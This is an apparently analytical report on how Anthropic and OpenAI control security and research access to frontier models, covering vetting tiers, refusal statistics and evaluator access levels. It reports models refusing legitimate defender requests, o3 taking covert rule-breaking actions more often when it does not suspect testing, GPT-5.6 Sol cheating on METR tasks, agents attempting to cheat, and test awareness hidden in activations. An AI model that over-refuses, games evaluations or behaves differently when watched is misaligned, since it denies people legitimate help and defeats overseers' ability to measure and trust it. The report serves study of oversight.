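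The figure includes sessions that the classifiers correctly interrupted, so it is not a false-positive rate either, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK took it for one. To give a false-positive rate for defenders, Anthropic would need to report what share of harmless security requests it blocked.

### Refusals at a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Scale AI, analysed how an earlier generation of models responded to 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American event in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts.

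The models refused most often on some of the most useful tasks. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (removing weaknesses from a computer's setup before an attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models never refused to help with reading logs, which shares little vocabulary with hacking. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

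The models were more likely to refuse students who said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or a defensive role, and 11.6% of those that didn't. One possible reason is that students mentioned their role mainly when they were asking for something risky. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of authorisation, and refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall may be chance, because they rewrote prompts that the models had already refused, and a model's answer can vary between attempts. The models refused half of the prompts that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but that figure must rest on few cases, because the published rates imply that only about one prompt in twenty mentioned authorisation at all.

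The pattern makes some sense from the developer's side, because anyone can type "I'm on the blue team", and people trying to jailbreak a model often do. A model that became more permissive in response would give attackers an easy way in. A claim of authorisation is useful only if someone checks it outside the conversation, which is the best argument for vetted-access programmes.

The study is now mostly of historical interest. It tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (which refused 19.5% of the prompts), GPT-4o (10.2%) and the open-weight Llama 3.3 (6.6%). Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, but they also counted vague answers that avoided useful detail, so some of their "refusals" were poor answers. They measured the models' own responses, whereas many of the blocks that defenders complained about in 2026 came from separate classifiers.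 The 12.2% figure could therefore be too high or too low for current systems.

### Tests and complaints in 2026

The nearest equivalent for 2026 models is a test OpenAI ran in August, which measured how often models completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary filters and 2.0% with the system-level filters removed for approved Daybreak Blue users. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

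Removing the classifiers made almost no difference here because Sol itself refused the requests. In one of OpenAI's examples, it refused, with or without the classifiers, to write a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac. For this kind of work, approved users needed a model that OpenAI had retrained. The test doesn't cover everyday defence, such as reading logs or hardening a server, where removing the classifiers may help much more. No public test seems to have tried the Scale AI prompts, or similar ones, on the models that defenders use now.

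GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on some tests. One tested how well the models found and reported vulnerabilities, and OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6-Cyber's lower score to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a difficult exploit-writing test when each model was limited to the standard 300 turns (rounds of interaction with the test system). Someone refused the specialised model therefore loses some capability, but mainly loses the ability to get certain requests answered.

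The evidence on everyday work is mostly complaints. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 sent routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8 during initial testing. The practitioner in SecurityBrief UK reported that ordinary terms such as "CVE" and "impact analysis" often triggered the same switch. These are anecdotes, and people who had no problems have less reason to speak up. But incident response and questions about past vulnerabilities are both on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so if the reports are accurate, the filters were rerouting work they were meant to allow.

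Anthropic then made the filters stricter. It had taken Fable 5 offline in June after a government order prompted by a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. When the model returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish the size of the increase.

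This was a poor trade judged by that one technique alone. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5, including Opus 4.8, the model that receives the blocked requests. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The new classifier therefore hindered attackers very little, while it interrupted programmers doing non-security work more often. The change can be justified only by the wider margin and by the chance that somebody would have developed the technique into something worse.

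### Filters on later models

Anthropic set narrower security filters for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which came out after Fable 5. Users can scan source code for vulnerabilities, sort security reports and write secure code with these models. Requests to generate exploits, carry out penetration tests or look for flaws in compiled programs may go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic has also begun to consider signals that an account is trustworthy.

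Safety filters can favour defenders in a simple way by allowing more work on source code than on compiled programs, because the company that makes a piece of software has its source code and an attacker often doesn't. This works less well for open-source software, where everyone has the code. It also doesn't help a hospital examine a medical device it has bought, since the hospital usually has only the compiled program.

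Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its classifiers still have a higher false-positive rate for security than for some other categories. When a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it if the reason was biology, the development of advanced AI models or an attempt to extract Claude's reasoning, but not if the reason was security. The company says it charges for the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September.

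OpenAI set a similar limit for GPT-6 Astra. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the general version reviews code and writes patches but won't produce a proof-of-concept exploit, a small demonstration that researchers use to show a flaw is real. OpenAI found that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that finding covers requests of every kind, so it may not hold for security requests.

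Both companies now let most people use their models to find and fix flaws in source code. They mainly withhold proof that a flaw is exploitable. Defenders need that proof to convince overworked maintainers, so they have to apply for approval.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In July, before the programme had tiers, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* set a target of two business days for deciding on applications. The company expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and warned that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked.

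Anthropic introduced three access tiers in October. Defense Access is for responding to intrusions, analysing malware and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for teams with permission to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks.

Several tasks covered by Defense Access, including malware analysis and incident response, also appear on Anthropic's July list of benign uses. In theory, nobody should need approval for these tasks, but when the tiers opened, Anthropic warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models. Some defenders therefore have to prove who they are to get reliable help with work that Anthropic considers benign.

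Individuals applying for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). From 15 December, that second proof must be one that a fake login page can't capture.

The checks for Red Team Access are much heavier. A company's own testing team must show that the company has an established security programme, such as by providing a recognised security certificate or evidence of a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also show that its testers are competent, through professional certificates, published research or a redacted report of past work. Everyone needs a background check and a device that the organisation controls.

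A firm that tests other companies' systems needs only one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must be at least a year old and employ at least two certified testers. A new one-person consultancy could therefore qualify with a single credited discovery but might otherwise be rejected, however skilled its owner is.

In October, Anthropic aimed to decide any application within seven business days. By early December, its target varied by tier, with two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but it acknowledged that Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews each organisation together with the US government. Applicants for the higher tiers can use a lower tier while they wait, if they qualify for it.

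After approval, an administrator on most products must still assign the access to particular staff. Companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud service wait about five more business days for the Mythos models. An organisation that exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users loses access for all of its teams until it is back under the limit.

Members must also let Anthropic keep records of what they do, unless they already have an exemption. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic deletes this data after 30 days in almost all cases and doesn't train new models on it, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The records help Anthropic detect misuse spread over many requests and should also help it reduce false positives. But they are awkward for security teams, which handle some of a company's most sensitive material, including details of flaws it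 hasn't fixed yet. Anthropic is working on a system that would let eligible customers store the records in cloud facilities they control. Until that system is available, most Amazon Bedrock customers cannot join through Bedrock, because it doesn't support the human review of flagged requests that Anthropic requires.

Some applicants will be rejected whatever evidence they provide. Anthropic considers the organisation's main business, its legal environment, the risk that it could be forced to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic does not say how it weighs these factors, so a company in a country where the authorities have strong powers to compel companies can't easily tell whether applying is worthwhile.

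### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI promised to be more open when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. A company representative told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that reviewing and verifying users would take time.

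OpenAI has kept extra barriers around its most permissive models ever since. In May, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). In June, approval under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* did not automatically include that model. Some users who received it still met persistent refusals, and in August OpenAI presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as a response to their complaints.

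Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, the tier for general models. OpenAI announced in August that approved individuals could also get Daybreak Red, the tier for specialised security models. By the end of November, it was accepting applications for Red only from businesses, although some individuals may have access as an exception.

Approval for Blue has also become less useful as new models have come out. It reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, it reduces them only for users whose organisation also has approval for Red. On the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue changes nothing. An independent researcher who has passed OpenAI's checks faces the same filters on GPT-6.2 Astra as any other customer.

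Organisations with Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI must verify their security setup before they can use it. Among other requirements, requests must come from a list of approved internet addresses. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits that researchers set, so OpenAI is relying partly on training to control what approved users can do with the model. Shao reported that OpenAI kept the first group small because it feared what the model could do in the wrong hands.

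OpenAI does not state how long a review takes, and paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. It bases its decision on the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability "to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". In April, OpenAI had promised clear and objective criteria. Unlike a photo ID check, judging how much an applicant would contribute to security in general does not meet that standard, and it seems likely to favour well-known firms.

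### How the two programmes compare

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, description of security work, secure logins | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of testing work, background checks, controlled devices | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Red Team security controls and more, proof of need, joint review with the US government | None |
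| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use, hardware security keys for individuals | None stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Security capabilities, intended use, risk | None stated |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Daybreak Red | Separate approval, verified security setup | None stated |

On paper, Anthropic now offers individuals better access than OpenAI does. Someone with Defense Access can use Anthropic's latest Mythos model with lighter filters, whereas Daybreak Blue leaves the filters on OpenAI's latest models unchanged. In April, their positions were nearly reversed, with Anthropic choosing large organisations and OpenAI planning to admit thousands of individuals. But Anthropic's lowest tier still excludes exploit development, so individuals who need a model for that have no regular way to get access at either company.

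Waiting times are harder to compare because OpenAI gives no target and Anthropic gives targets but not actual times. A two-day wait matters little to a team planning next month's work, but a great deal to a company that has just discovered an intruder and can't use the model to examine the malware. Security teams can avoid this by applying in advance, but those with the fewest staff are the least likely to have done so.

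Neither company lets approved users simply pass their access on to clients. This hurts small organisations, which often hire outside firms to protect them. Under Anthropic's rules, a security firm needs further approval before its staff can use the models on a client's systems, which takes about a week. The client may see only finished work, such as a report or a patch. Daybreak is for internal use, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate programme that lets approved partners build the models into their products and services.

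These products could reach many people who would never pass the vetting themselves. Anthropic argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a patch or an alert. Since August, business customers of Claude Security have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, but they cannot ask the model for anything else. Each finding comes with a severity rating and a suggested fix.

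This seems to suit most small defenders better than applying individually, because they want the repaired software and have no use for the exploit. Its reach is limited so far. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications from firms that wanted to build such products. By early December it was, but only for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. A hospital that depends on one of these firms doesn't need to be vetted itself, but it has to wait until the firm has passed vetting.

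## What safety researchers can do at each level of access

Security teams mostly want a model to do work for them. Safety researchers also use models as tools, to write code or run experiments, and for that they need the strongest version with few interruptions. But many of them also study the model itself, which requires a different kind of access. They may learn more from a weaker model if they can look inside it, retrain it and compare it with earlier versions.

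### What researchers said they needed in 2023

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) is an early study of what access safety research needs. It draws on 66 safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers, and sorts access into five kinds. Sampling means sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to them. Fine-tuning means training the model further. The other three are inspecting a model's internals, modifying them, and getting background material such as training data and related models of different sizes.

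Of the 37 papers written at private firms, 26 studied only the firm's own models. Academics mostly used open models. Only six papers relied entirely on a developer's hosted service, and five of those tested how models behave. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making a model act as its users and developers intend) relied on a hosted service alone. The sample overrepresents company insiders because Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them.

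Published papers also leave out projects nobody could start, so the interviews are better evidence of the research that closed models prevented. Seven academics said access often decided which projects they pursued. One wanted to study how a model's behaviour changes after fine-tuning, which was impossible without fine-tuning access.

Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would give trusted researchers output probabilities, fine-tuning, related models, more information and old versions that stay available. A year later, developers offered parts of this. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that many services allowed sampling and fine-tuning, but researchers often couldn't access the safety filters or the base model (the version before a developer trains it to be a helpful assistant). Developers also chose who took part,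 which let them favour research that suited their priorities.

### Answers and probabilities

A researcher with ordinary access to a chatbot or hosted service can run behavioural tests by writing scenarios, sending them to the model and scoring its responses. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models this way. The median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Few other methods could cover so many companies' models, because behavioural tests require only the access that a paying customer has.

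Behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of finding nothing.

Output probabilities help researchers measure rare behaviour. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model would begin its answer to a dangerous request with "Yes" once in 1,000 tries. A researcher who saw only the answers would need thousands of attempts to measure that rate, but one who saw the probabilities could read off 0.1% after a single query. The method is harder to apply to long answers, because a model can word the same harmful advice in many ways.

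*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists more precise estimates as the main benefit of seeing probabilities. It cites OpenAI's practice in 2023 as an example of a developer showing probabilities to outsiders.

### Reading and editing the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Customers often see only a summary, but developers have given some outside testers the full text. The full text can show whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or chose not to. It can also show that the model suspects it is being tested, which matters because that suspicion might make it behave better.

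Researchers who can edit a model's reasoning can test whether the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model that Apollo, which tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI. They measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

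The two edits had opposite effects, so disruption from the editing itself is unlikely to explain the results. An ordinary test would have caught only about half of the misconduct that o3 showed once the suspicion was gone. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells this kind of testing and is asking for more access, but the experiment supports the conclusion. The experiment would have been impossible through a standard service, which doesn't let users rewrite a model's reasoning partway through.

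The method works only if models write down that they suspect a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found references to being tested far less often in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than in GPT-5.5's. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning them, and researchers can't tell which from the text of its reasoning.

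### Retraining a model and removing its filters

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples the researcher chooses. It can bring out abilities or harmful tendencies that safety training has hidden, and it lets researchers test repairs. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of repairs for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, an AI agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model, tested it and tried again.

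Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. On deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average. Methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers closed 20%, though the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing the results. One run took more than 150 attempts, so this research can involve a lot of retraining.

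Testers who want to know the most a model could do for an attacker need a version without the usual safeguards. Otherwise a low score may only reflect filters that an attacker might later get around. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called "railfree", along with the ordinary version and the model's raw reasoning. METR set out to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task it can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

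Sol cheated on some of the tasks. According to eWeek (2026), METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, which is beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable. METR had unusually good access to Sol but still couldn't get a dependable number, because the test wasn't built for a model that cheats so much.

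### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a large set of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. To check whether a model suspects a test but doesn't say so, they might collect its activations on obvious tests and on realistic requests, train a probe to tell the two sets apart, and then run it on new conversations.

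Anthropic used probes of this kind, along with a tool that turns activations into text, on Claude Mythos Preview. It found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, but explicit statements of suspicion only 0.8% of the time. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed most signs of test awareness. However, the probes might have been reacting to something that often comes with a test, such as artificial wording. Anthropic got better evidence by suppressing the internal pattern, which made some forms of misbehaviour more common, as had happened when Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning.

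All of this work on Mythos Preview came from its developer. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full access to the internals of a closed model. This lack of access also limits how well outsiders can check safeguards. For example, the classifiers that OpenAI added to GPT-5.6 Sol work on its activations, so an outsider with ordinary access can see when an answer stops but can't examine the signal that stopped it.

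Anyone with the hardware can do safety research on an open-weight model without asking permission. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that some alignment and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) needs direct access to the weights. It also says that the weights alone aren't enough to reproduce a model's training, which also requires the data and code.

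### Training data and earlier versions

Training data can help explain why a model behaves as it does. If a model threatens a user, it may be reproducing text from its training data, or it may have generalised in a worrying way from harmless examples. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees couldn't tell which explanation was right without access to the data. Bucknall and Trager also describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the developer hadn't, which invalidated the explanation.

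Researchers can use checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to see when a behaviour appears and what each stage of training contributes. In its August study, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of the company's alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The best solution used only about 2,000 training examples.

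An outsider with access only to the finished Opus 4.8 couldn't have run that experiment, because it already contains Anthropic's fixes. Some questions also require company records. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a method for checking whether training has hidden evidence of worse misbehaviour. The method requires knowing what went wrong inside the company and how the company responded.

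### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate conditions. A tester may have deep access for only three days, or have a month but no idea what instructions the developer has built into the product. They propose three levels that combine these conditions as follows.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
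|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, raw reasoning, checkpoints, versions without refusal training, and the option of switching filters off | Built-in instructions, topics covered in training, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Also tool settings and detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 working days |
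| AL3 | Also activations, gradients (how changing each weight would change the result) and direct access to the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

By this standard, the raw reasoning and unfiltered model that METR received count as the lowest level of access. The levels reflect how Charnock and colleagues interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The figure of 20 working days comes from the code, but testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had less than a week.

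Access, time and knowledge of the model can sometimes make up for one another. For instance, output probabilities give testers more precise results from fewer queries, which helps when time is short. But some problems, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), are very hard to find from the model's answers alone, however much a tester knows about the model. Deeper access also tends to require more time, because testers have to build tools for it.

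The framework is for evaluators who work with a developer, usually before release, and it suits academics less well. An academic may need the same version of a model to stay available for a year, and none of the three levels includes this. Bucknall and Trager had made such continued access one of their main recommendations.

### The model as a research assistant

Access to a strong model can speed up safety research even when the researcher is studying a different model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The strong model learned from examples the weak one provided. A score of 0 meant the strong model performed no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 meant it performed as well as it could.

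Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days and scored 0.97, for about $18,000. They studied small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and anyone could buy access to Opus 4.6, so a well-funded university group could have done the same work. If the best assistant is a restricted model, people with access to it can study all models faster, including open ones.

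*Model access for third-parties*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists five ways that outsiders can fall behind. A company may never release its best model, release it late, put safeguards on it, charge too much for it or withhold the means to retrain it. The post predicts that public models will trail internal ones by three to six months, and argues that the same delay will put outsiders further behind as progress accelerates. It projects that insiders' advantage could grow from about twofold to sixtyfold.

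That projection assumes an extreme acceleration in AI research, so it is a poor guide to what outsiders are losing now. Anthropic chose its supervision problem partly because progress on it is easy to score, which isn't true of most safety research. The agents also needed monitoring, since a model that checked transcripts in the August study found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600. For now, lacking the newest model slows a lab somewhat, and filters that block legitimate research requests can slow it more.

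### When findings from open models carry over

A researcher who can't inspect the internals of a restricted model can often study an open-weight one and hope that the result also holds for the restricted model. Anthropic's two studies had different outcomes. In the August study, the best repairs that agents developed for ten alignment failures still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones used to develop the repairs.

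In April, Anthropic tried its agents' most effective supervision method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system. The method had achieved a nearly perfect score on small Qwen models, but it produced no statistically significant improvement on Sonnet 4. Anthropic had tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so a better trial might have found a benefit. The company also noticed that its agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they were given. Even among small models, the method's score fell from 0.97 on chat tasks to 0.47 on coding.

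In the work on Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 searched for new repairs directly on the checkpoint, so this is not a third case. It suggests that a search method can carry over even if a particular repair doesn't. An outsider can develop the method on an open model, but somebody still has to run it on the restricted one.

Measured failure rates are the results least likely to carry over from open models to closed ones, so a rate from an open model is not a sound estimate for a closed one. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) gave closed models an average alignment score of 4.05 and open models 3.41, and the nine lowest-scoring of its 24 models were all open. The study of robotic health attendants found a much wider gap.

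A company's open model isn't a reliable substitute for researchers who want to study its closed one. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B ranked seventh of 24 models in *Pressure Reveals Character*, but *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found it much less safe than the company's closed GPT-5.2 when both worked as agents.

Researchers can't simply correct for a model's size, because *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general relationship between size and safety. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family and less safe in several others, including Qwen and Llama. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that removing safeguards made more difference in larger models, but it covered only two families.

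Some behaviours don't exist in weaker models. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models keep track of what "x" and "y" stand for in a conversation. GPT-4 did this easily, while the open models of the time did it poorly, so there was little in them to study. Open models have improved a lot since then, but the newest abilities still tend to appear first in closed ones.

Open models are therefore most useful for developing methods and finding mechanisms, provided they already show the behaviour being studied. A result is more likely to carry over to a restricted model if it holds across several model families and sizes, but only a test on the restricted model can confirm that it carries over. The April method had never been required to hold across several families and sizes.

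*Position* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, requiring leading companies to release small "analog" models trained to imitate their large ones. Outsiders could study the internals of these models and share their findings with the developer. A small copy should resemble the restricted model more closely than an unrelated open model does, but it could still lack properties that appear only at full size. The scheme also depends on the developer trying the outsiders' methods and reporting the results.

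### Why developers limit researchers' access

Developers worry most that somebody will steal the weights. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* acknowledges that a thief could use the model for harm or publish it, and that publication would destroy much of its commercial value. But researchers can study a model's internals without having their own copy, either by sending instructions to the developer's servers and getting back only the results, or by working in a secure room on the developer's premises.

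This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. According to Charnock and colleagues, an outsider can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model itself. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another.

A developer can copy a stronger model without access to its internals by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists some requests related to distillation among those that Claude Fable 5 passes to a weaker model. Anyone with an account can collect ordinary answers, so the fear of copying is a weak reason to refuse them to a few known researchers. It is a better reason to be careful with raw reasoning, which customers don't normally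 receive.

Misuse is the main concern with unfiltered models. A dishonest evaluator could use one to plan an attack, but even an honest evaluator could lose control of the model. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models' activity had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside testing partners. Evaluators who receive an unfiltered model need to have good intentions and a well-isolated place to run it.

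Training data may contain private information or trade secrets, and publishing details about it could expose the developer to legal claims. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, in which researchers would write their analysis using fake data. The developer would then run it on the real data and return only the results.

Bucknall and Trager suggest giving more access to researchers who have earned more trust, with an independent board or outside organisation deciding who qualifies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends shared definitions of access levels and warns against letting security concerns block safety-critical tests. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes specialised hardware that would let evaluators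 measure a model's internal computations without seeing its weights, and would control what information leaves the system.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how Google tried part of this approach in August 2026. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even its operator can't look into. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or answers. Hiding the questions also prevents a developer from training its next model on them.

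The pilot used a small model, and the evaluators tested it with prompts, so the pilot doesn't yet show that outsiders can safely study the internals of a leading model. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations.

Legal agreements are simpler, but they can make the research less independent. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. A company has good reason to check for leaked secrets, but it could also use its right of approval to soften criticism. Heavy restrictions on researchers could also do the most harm now. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Position Paper* that if today's models are less dangerous than later ones will be, now may be a critical period for studying them.

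## Delays and blocked requests in outside safety research

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. Most outside safety researchers first got a model of that class 15 weeks later, on 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Anthropic withdrew it within days. Poireault (2026) reported its return on 1 July in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Even then, its filters blocked some of the work safety researchers wanted to do.

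### How long researchers wait

Evaluators given access before release can start earlier but often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most in 2025, far short of the 20 working days in the EU code. In one to three weeks, testers can run existing benchmarks and try common jailbreaks, which often reveal only the obvious problems. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to the model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Comparable figures for the leading models of 2026 don't seem to be public.

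Evaluators without early access have to test the commercial product, so customers already have the model by the time evaluators find anything dangerous. The product's filters may also hide what the model can do, and request limits may keep the sample too small for a reliable result.

Longer testing windows also have drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to the evaluation, and over 20 working days the model may change so much that the results no longer describe the version customers get. If the developer holds up the release until testing ends, every researcher it did not select waits longer.

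Nobody seems to have published how long safety researchers wait after applying for access. Anthropic's target waits of two days to two weeks are for security teams. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) describes an older Anthropic scheme for safety researchers. Members get $1,000 in credits, sometimes more, but must follow the standard usage policies. $1,000 would have covered about an eighteenth of the cost of Anthropic's experiment with nine AI research agents.

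| Cause of delay | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No access before general release | Mythos-class models, February to June 2026 | 15 weeks |
| Short testing window | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, 2025 | A week or less to test |
| Application | Anthropic's programme for security teams | Targets of two days to two weeks |
| Application | Programmes for safety researchers | No published figure |
| Filters | Everyday biology questions on Fable 5 | About eight weeks |
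| Withdrawal | Fable 5, June 2026 | Under three weeks |

### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 had filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. Users received a notice when one of these filters passed their request to Claude Opus 4.8. Another restriction gave no notice, and Anthropic described it only in the model's system card, a 319-page document on its safety testing. The passage is on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

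The restriction covered requests about developing frontier LLMs (the most advanced large language models), such as how to build the systems that train them or design the chips they run on. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. It planned to alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activations, or use a version of the model with a small amount of extra training.

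Anthropic explained in the same document that it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies it worried about most were the most willing to break them.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply a heavy effect on a few users. If those organisations sent an average number of requests, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests. The true share is probably lower, because organisations that develop AI tend to send more requests than average.

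Researchers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. The critics included safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic.

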